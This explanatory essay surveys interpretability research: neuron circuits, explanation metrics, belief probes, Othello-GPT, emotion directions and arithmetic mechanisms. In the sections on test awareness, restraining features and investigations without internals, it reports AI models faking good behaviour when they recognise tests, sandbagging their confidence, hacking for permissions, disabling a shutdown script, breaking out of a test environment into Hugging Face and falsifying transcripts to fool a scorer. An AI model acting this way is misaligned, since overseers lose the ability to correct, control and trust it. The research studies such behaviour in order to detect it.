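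In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether such neurons are useful. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without any training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. By comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning, the researchers could also find the neurons behind a hidden behaviour such as a backdoor. The same comparison helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested seem to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

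### Circuits made of neurons

Evidence for reading neurons directly had begun to appear in November 2025, with work at the research organisation Transluce that was published at a conference in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as those made of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the MLP's output vector, whose entries are sums over thousands of neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that vector.

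The remaining gap came from the way researchers estimated each neuron's importance. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron on pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent", where the verb should change from "are" to "is". They used the formula for attribution patching, but took the gradient from a simplified model. As in an attribution graph, this model freezes the attention weights and normalisation factors, along with the nonlinear part of each neuron's gate. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, as a SwiGLU neuron does, the method halves the gradient so that it doesn't count their joint effect twice. The method needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in the study needed ten.

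With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. That is a tiny fraction of the model's neurons, even though a neuron at two token positions counts as two. However, the test replaced the other neurons with their averages but left the attention heads working as usual, so the circuit doesn't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb.

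Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment, first done on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, small sets of neurons represented steps such as getting from the city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. So at least one of the best-known results from attribution graphs doesn't require a transcoder, which can take thousands of hours of computing to train. Using neurons also avoids error nodes, because nothing is approximated. But the sentences in these tasks are very uniform. On a wider range of tasks, Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so a circuit of neurons may describe only the prompt it came from.

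Researchers can also train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Some of the resulting circuits were small enough to follow completely. In a circuit that closes strings in Python code, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

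Making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, well under 1% of the number in Llama 3.1 8B. Sparsity could still help even if ordinary neurons are as readable as Cammarata believes. His claim is mostly about what each neuron does, while sparse weights also limit how many connections someone has to follow, a limit ordinary models lack.

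### Unusual inputs and combinations of neurons

The inputs that matter most for safety may be the ones that appear least often in test data. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests harder ones: jailbreaks, gibberish, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A useful explanation should predict the model's behaviour in these cases better than reading the prompt does. The texts Goodfire's agents wrote went beyond the corpus in strength, but only in the direction each description already suggested. In Haiku, the attribution graph for a disguised malware request consisted almost entirely of error nodes. A graph made of neurons would have no error nodes there, but the neurons' usual descriptions might not apply.

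Even accurate descriptions of every neuron might not explain the model, because a concept could depend on a pattern across many neurons that none of their descriptions captures. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, the directions along which activations varied most gave more complete explanations than individual neurons did, and that participants in a user study found those directions easier to interpret. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, whose late layers became readable only after changes to the architecture. Nobody has published the same comparison for a current language model.

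*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata accepts it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In the same article, Christopher Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Both spoke in October, before the studies by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap appeared. Those studies give the claim about individual neurons much better support. They do much less to answer Potts's objection that the underlying problems are no easier, because a reader of the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to work out how some 286,000 active neurons combine to produce each token.

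## How much of a frontier model is explained

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. He also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public a false impression of the field. Both estimates could be true of the same model, because Cammarata counts parts whose individual jobs he can recognise, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation anyone understands.

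The choice of what to count can easily produce a gap this large. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons in 32 layers, which makes about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. In each pair, the earlier neuron might influence the later one through the residual stream. A team that labelled 90% of the neurons and checked ten million of the pairs would have covered only 0.01% of the possible connections. This is only an illustration, since *Media Monitor* doesn't give the method behind Hilton's figure. Most of the connections presumably matter little, so the 0.01% could understate what the team knew as much as the 90% overstates it.

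Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far. His evidence also comes from models with published weights. testingthewaters points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on AI labs' own models, whose architectures are secret, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

### Four measures that don't convert into one another

Earlier studies measured how much they had explained in four main ways:

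| What the researchers count | Result | Model | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with one main job | About 90% of neuron poles | Qwen3-32B | How the parts combine |
| Variance in activations that a dictionary reconstructs | At least 65%, in one layer | Claude 3 Sonnet | Small signals that the model relies on |
| Prompts with a satisfying attribution graph | About a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Most of what happens on each prompt |
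| Performance left when the explanation replaces activations | That of a model with 10% of the training compute, for one layer | GPT-4 | Whether a person can follow the replacement |

The share of variance that a dictionary of features reconstructs is a poor measure of how much of a model it explains, because this measure gives all variation equal weight. The J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations, yet removing its most active directions almost eliminated correct answers to two-step questions. A dictionary could in principle reconstruct 90% of the variance and miss the J-space entirely.

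Performance is closer to what most people mean by explaining the whole model, but the usual score overstates how much is explained, as it did for the GPT-4 dictionary. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a model typically made it perform no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Explaining a whole circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

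Some invented numbers show how such a large loss can look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, no amount of training could bring it below 1.7, and the gap above 1.7 halves whenever training compute rises a hundredfold. Inserting the autoencoder raises the loss to 2.3. The gap has doubled, from 0.3 to 0.6, so the model now predicts text about as well as one trained with a hundredth of the compute. If setting the layer to zero would give a loss of 12, the usual score is

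(12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0) = 97%

The same result is therefore 97% on one scale and 1% on another. Nanda agreed with the criticism but replied that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so the conversion into compute is uncertain. He typically reports the plain rise in loss. Bushnaq also warned that a dictionary might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

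Even recovering all of the model's performance wouldn't be enough, because an exact copy of the model would do that and explain nothing. In a reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao, whose team trained the large GPT-4 dictionary, proposed a second score for how well people can explain when each feature activates. Progress would then mean improving one score without worsening the other.

### Hilton's test for complete understanding

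In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) asked what it would mean to understand a frontier model's computation completely, starting with models of fewer than 1,500 parameters. His intermediate target is to estimate a model's loss at least as accurately as sampling would for the same amount of computation, but without running the model on any sample inputs, so a copy of the model would not be enough.

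Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x), where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Estimating its average output from 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06. Someone who knows the function and the distribution can derive the exact average, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, with almost no computation. In a network, the inputs to each neuron depend on one another, so the calculation also requires knowing how they vary together. A copy of the network doesn't help with this, because running it only produces samples. Labels help only if they are precise enough to use in the calculation.

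Such estimates could be valuable for detecting rare failures. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a calculation from the weights might catch it.

Hilton's models do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, yet he reports that the target can be surprisingly hard to reach. By this standard, nobody is close to understanding a frontier model. But the test doesn't yield a percentage, so it can't confirm the 0.01%. Most practical uses of interpretability also need much less than an accurate estimate of the model's overall loss.

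### How good labels can give a bad prediction

Accurate knowledge of the parts can still leave the output hard to predict. Suppose a model has to choose between "Mary" and "John", and ten neurons decide the matter. Five of them each add 10 to Mary's lead, and the other five each subtract 9.8. The true lead is

5 × 10 − 5 × 9.8 = 1

so the model answers "Mary". Now suppose every neuron has a good label, from which a reader can predict its contribution with a typical error of 1, or about 10%. If the errors are independent, their sum is typically √10 ≈ 3.2, three times the lead. With normally distributed errors, the reader would predict "Mary" only about 62% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin.

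If all ten neurons had pushed towards Mary, her lead would have been 99 and the same errors would have been harmless. The labels are equally good in both cases, so scoring them doesn't distinguish the two. Real models do contain opposing components, such as the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

Even exact labels would not show how the labeled parts work together. Someone who knows that two switches are both up can't tell whether the lamp is on without knowing the wiring. The labels also have gaps, which add up in a large model. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to stay close to its normal predictions. Nobody has published an audit of that model like Cammarata's, but if 90% of those neurons had one main function, about 28,600 per token would not.

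### Whether a short explanation exists

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that more work will close these gaps. They think researchers have conflicting aims, because they want a highly detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to grasp, ideally using only short-term memory. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider such a compression, of at least a billion to one, unlikely to succeed. They add that researchers merely assume that AI reasoning consists of specific processes that humans can grasp.

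The argument is most convincing for knowledge that has no pattern. A model knows the boroughs of London, the endings of irregular verbs and the plots of many novels, and none of these follows from the others. No description much shorter than a list could reproduce all these facts. A short explanation has to leave almost everything out, so it is fair to ask how anyone knows that the omitted part is safe.

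The size in terabytes probably overstates the problem, since models can often tolerate some rounding or removal of weights. Even a thousandfold reduction would leave gigabytes, but nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. No one person has read all the millions of lines of code in an operating system, but engineers can maintain it by looking up the parts they need. This works only if the parts are fairly separate, and the evidence that they are in language models is mixed. Li and Subramani found that ablating one task's circuit often damaged other tasks about as much as that one.

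An explanation can also be short because it answers a narrow question, such as why a model refused a particular request. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, attribute the field's practical successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fuller understanding, arguing that researchers have found increasingly simple circuits that remain rigorously faithful, and that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. Its latest example, the work on sparse circuits, studies models still far smaller than the ones people use.

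AI agents have made very long explanations practical by reducing the human labour they take. Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments on neurons "at agentic scale", and Goodfire's agents have already tested and described neurons one by one, the kind of work that took people months in Chinchilla. But an agent that has studied a million neurons must still summarise them for a person, and that summary requires the kind of compression that Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt is possible. People could instead let AI systems act on explanations that no human has read, but they would then have to trust those systems, and interpretability was partly meant to avoid the need for such trust.

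### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In an essay, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now works on problems that it considers critical to making artificial general intelligence go well and where its skills give it an advantage. It measures progress with proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. For example, one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it. The team starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to complex ones only when those fail.

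Nanda and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Rapid progress in AI had created new problems to study, and, judging by the field's record, near-complete reverse engineering still seemed "far out of reach". They now think the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to achieve more.

Their reasons include a failure to scale, but in the complexity of what the tools could explain more than in model size. They report that researchers applied sparse autoencoders to frontier models without anything breaking, but couldn't interpret the results. The team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but it couldn't say how low the error needed to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. Tests on practical tasks were more informative, and on many of them the autoencoders did no better than simpler methods. The essay, as quoted by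 Henry (2026) in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, also says that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

Nanda and colleagues see some value in ambitious work and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. One commenter objected that their way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want some researchers to continue it, but think it already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it.

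### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, for most of its history, the team mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to describe what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Work on the J-lens seems to fit that description, because it concerns a shared store of concepts rather than individual neurons or features.

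Lindsey's first reason is new needs. Developers often monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, but this may get less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents need to be explained, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its transcript may not reveal.

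These reasons for wanting interpretability sooner don't imply that decomposition failed to scale. But a team that expected to finish decomposing its models soon would have less reason to change direction. Nanda and colleagues are more explicit about the limits of the old programme, while Lindsey stresses the demand for answers now.

### A model that recognised its tests

The best-known practical result involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, after which the rate rose to about 8%.

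That is good evidence that the score of 0% depended on the model recognising the tests. It doesn't establish how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the case to argue for judging methods by tasks like this one, because the simple steering method had worked better than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders.

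The uncertainty was greater for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's account of several findings in the model's system card, reports that a linear probe detected awareness of being tested 8 to 17% of the time. Suppressing this awareness made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the awareness was removed, so the small effects could mean that awareness hardly mattered or that most of it remained. Anthropic also wrote less obvious tests, which avoid this problem.

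### Features that restrained the model

The same system card covers cases in which Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to give itself more permissions. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found that features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active at the time. Suppressing the features for risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive. These features had apparently helped it recognise danger and hold back, rather than driving the behaviour as their activity seemed to suggest.

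The labels and their link to the behaviour were plausible, but an engineer who relied on them without testing them through an intervention would have made the model less safe. The experiment corrected that mistake but did not explain why the model sometimes went ahead despite identifying the risk. The researchers guessed that repeated failure on the legitimate task had led it to take drastic measures.

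In another case, Mythos Preview came across the answers to a test. A second model, trained to translate activations into sentences, translated its activations as a decision to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. Mythos Preview then did so, which supports the translation. But such translators sometimes guess, and one case doesn't show how often they are right.

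### Investigations without model internals

Researchers don't always need to examine a model's internals to explain its behavior. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish its mathematics problems and comply. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they did not use more resource-intensive methods.

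Written reasoning is less dependable when a model expects someone to read it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents believed a scorer would read the transcripts, and they had researched how to falsify them. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones.

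The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. Henry supports such monitoring but argues that reading activations would be harder for a model to defeat by behaving well when watched. That advantage could disappear if developers trained the model to avoid detection by a probe. Astral Codex Ten explains that training can move a concept to a direction the probe doesn't measure. METR could not test what the activations would have added at Hugging Face because it had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers had none either.

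## Whether meaningful internal states amount to understanding

The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. To look for such a belief in their activations, investigators would first have to decide what counts as one. Three claims are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a state carries information about something, so an observer could predict that thing from it. A stronger claim is that the model itself uses the state as information about that thing. The strongest is that the model understands it, which depends on how many such states fit together.

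A system can carry information about something without understanding it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz discuss a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. Someone who knows what jet streams look like could still find them in the simulation, but nobody would conclude that the climate model understands them. Similarly, a probe that reads a property from a language model's activations may show only that the activations carry information about that property.

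### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal mark of truth, something by which a model tags a sentence as true or false and which then helps determine its output. Some critics rule this out in advance because language models only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution rewarded reproduction, yet people often track the truth. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

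| Condition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | On most test sentences, other properties coincide with truth |
| Coherence | The beliefs fit together logically and survive rewording | Many properties other than truth are coherent |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | The result depends on how good the method is |
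| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | The effect on behaviour also depends on the model's aims |

Probes can test the first three criteria, which are accuracy, coherence and uniformity. An earlier probe for true statements scored over 80% on common facts, but its test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, so the probe had evidently found something other than truth. Researchers can test coherence even when nobody knows the answer. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's degrees of belief in the two should add up to one. But a probe could instead detect whether most Westerners believe a statement, which is also a roughly coherent property. On uniformity, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true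 from false could differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention. If researchers pushed a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then advised someone to take a newspaper out in the rain, that would suggest it had been relying on the belief. In general the test is harder, because true beliefs help both a model whose goal is to inform and one whose goal is to deceive, but the two behave differently. An intervention can show that a state affects behaviour without showing that it does so in the way a belief would.

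Geiger, Harding and Icard require that any representation be capable of error, and error requires a standard of correctness. One answer is that training supplies this standard, a view Beckmann and Queloz take from Mollo and Millière. Training keeps a state because the state helps with a task, much as evolution keeps a heart because it pumps blood. If a state's function is to represent cats, then it is in error when it activates in response to a fox.

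### A board inside a model of Othello

Use is easier to test in a game, because the rules determine what an intervention should change. Beckmann and Queloz review experiments on Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show what colour a disc is now. The model reliably produced legal moves. It did so even in games that began with one particular opening, though its developers had left all such games, a quarter of those possible, out of the training data.

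In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of every square on the Othello board from the model's activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly, but non-linear ones had an error rate of only 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to distinguish "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so whose disc it is matters more than its colour. A probe can therefore fail simply because researchers have chosen the wrong property.

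Both teams also edited the internal board by flipping a disc's colour or erasing a disc in the activations. The model then made moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) thinks this strengthens the case that the model really has an attitude to a proposition, such as "there is a black disc on e4".

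Whether the model understands Othello is a separate question. It also relies on narrow rules, including one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Near the end of a game, it seems to depend less on its internal representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are then enough. A model could also pass all of these tests without representing what it takes to win. Li and colleagues found that the predictions of a version trained on random games depended mainly on the squares that made each move legal, while those of a version trained on championship games also depended on squares far from the move, as an expert's choice would.

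### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The equivalent experiment on a large model is less clear-cut, because no rules specify what should follow from fear or desperation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about a character who feels that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories for that emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text. This gave one direction per emotion.

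These directions respond to situations as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a cheerful user reports that Tylenol has taken away all their pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed one digit of the dose, raising it from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in later layers, even though the user still claimed to feel great.

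The model also uses the directions. The researchers tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5, less prone to spotting tests than the released one, in a blackmail scenario like that of the J-lens study. They steered the model by adding a vector about 5% as long as a typical activation:

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
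| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Nanda's doubt about the test-awareness experiment applies here too, since the effect may come partly from the altered text. But the researchers also gave the model programming tasks it could not pass without cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with equally strong steering towards it. In one transcript they examined closely, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

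None of this shows that Claude has moods. The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and they do so in the same way for the user, characters in stories and the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect emotions that a character feels but doesn't express. It did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but the ordinary texts that activated it most had little emotional content. If the model tracks a lasting emotional state, it may do so by attending to earlier tokens. The researchers call the directions' influence on behaviour "functional emotions" and leave open whether a language model could experience anything.

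### Narrow rules or rotation in arithmetic

Two studies that examined some of the same models give very different descriptions of how those models add. Addition should be an easier case, since everyone agrees on what a correct answer is and on at least one method for reaching it.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the eight-billion-parameter version, they found a circuit that kept 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. No single rule picks out 158, but the small increases that many neurons make to its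 logit add up. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules, and conclude that the models neither apply a robust algorithm nor memorise answers. However, they counted a match when the overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and those the rule predicted was above 60%, so a matched neuron may also do other things.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B. In their account, a model represents a number a as

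helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C places these nine values in the activation space. The first value puts the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair puts it on a circle that repeats after T steps, like a clock face. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles, for which it can use identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

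For 36 + 59, the angles work out as follows:

| Period T | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined | What it reveals about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to tell numbers below 100 apart if the model could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes 95 much easier to tell from 94 or 96. 95 and 195 have the same angle on each of the four circles, so only the line can separate them.

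To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the representation of the first number into a run on a different sum. At the most effective layer, patching in the full activation raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the nine-value helix and 6.13 for the nine directions along which activations vary most. The helix did worse than those directions on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

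The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be reading the circle with period 10, and one that responds to a range of answers could be reading the line and the largest circle. Consistent with this, Kantamneni and Tegmark were able to model the inputs of individual neurons in terms of helices. The dispute is still more than verbal, because a rotation should work about equally well for all pairs of numbers, while a set of separate rules may leave gaps. GPT-J correctly adds only 80.5% of pairs of numbers below 100, which could mean either gaps or imprecise rotation.

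Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at around 92, while others work out that it ends in 95 and in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

Haiku repeated a textbook explanation of addition for a sum it had done another way. This mismatch is better evidence that the model lacks insight into its own processing than that it doesn't understand addition. The method it described is a correct one, and people can't describe how they recognise a face or recall that 6 + 9 is 15 either. A model's explanation of its method therefore can't replace an examination of the mechanism.

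### Levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that such cases call for a more precise notion of understanding. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is an example.
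- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and may keep track of changing facts, as Othello-GPT does.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Their main example of principled understanding is a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all the new ones right. Training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact general method over a long table of memorised answers. The method was rotation on circles, at five frequencies. Ablations showed that this method had developed gradually alongside the memorised answers, before the model's performance on new sums suddenly improved.

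Large models rarely offer such a clean example. They contain what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general rules, which run in parallel without much central control. Researchers studying logical inference found a circuit that correctly handles the form of an argument. But models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations", because mechanisms that respond to the content overwhelm that circuit. Since a model can have a mechanism for valid inference and still misjudge a valid argument, it is more useful to ask which mechanism determines a given answer than whether the model understands logic in general.

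People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice and override them, and that people look for a few principles that explain many facts. They therefore accept that models have forms of understanding, but don't think this is reason to trust a model as they would a person. Their levels of understanding make the question much easier to investigate, because researchers can look for each kind of connection. A sceptic could still object that connections between internal states don't by themselves amount to understanding anything outside the model.

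### From active concepts to beliefs and goals

Knowing which concepts are active in a model is often not enough to predict what it will do. Chalmers points out that "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a model that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that wants a war. The security-risk features that restrained Claude Mythos Preview were easy to misread for the same reason.

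Chalmers therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to identify attitudes such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. The long-term aim is a "thought log" of a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 wins, then the goal of making that move. He draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind to determine what a state represents. The first is based on what the state correlates with, which probes measure, and the second on what it leads the system to do, which interventions test. Most philosophers doubt that either principle is enough alone. Correlation works better for perception than for abstract ideas like democracy, and a state's effects are often compatible with several interpretations.

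No current method produces such a log. With probes, researchers have to choose the propositions beforehand, and sparse autoencoders mostly list concepts without showing how they combine. Feng and colleagues got further with a small set of facts by using one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. This let them read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders write whole sentences, which is closer to Chalmers's aim, but those sentences can be guesses. A sentence also doesn't show whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or is only considering it.

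Some internal states may have no good description in words. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) presents interpretability as a search for relations between a model's internal organisation and the descriptions available to people. The Claude models' J-space covers only the part of that organisation close to words. Chalmers allows for propositions that human languages can't express and suggests that a log might need new notation for them.

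He defines attitudes broadly so that researchers can study an AI system's beliefs and goals without first settling whether it has a mind. By his definition, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, so finding such an attitude is not evidence of understanding.

### Whether meaning depends on the world outside

One objection is that even a perfect map of a model's internals would not show what its states are about. Suppose that people somewhere play a game with the same rules and notation as Othello, but with pebbles moved between two kinds of basket. A model trained on records of that game could have exactly the same weights as Othello-GPT, so nothing inside either model would show whether its states were about discs or pebbles.

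Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that meaning depends partly on a speaker's surroundings, a view called externalism. He imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves like water. The word "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ there, even if the speakers' internal states are the same. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because text gives it the form of language without the things and intentions that language is about.

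*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three replies. Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. Few people have perceived a quark or a prime number, and text contains the relations that give such words their meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can inherit reference from a community. People who know only Peano's name can still refer to the mathematician because others used the name before them. Pavlick treats the question as empirical and would check whether a model's representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

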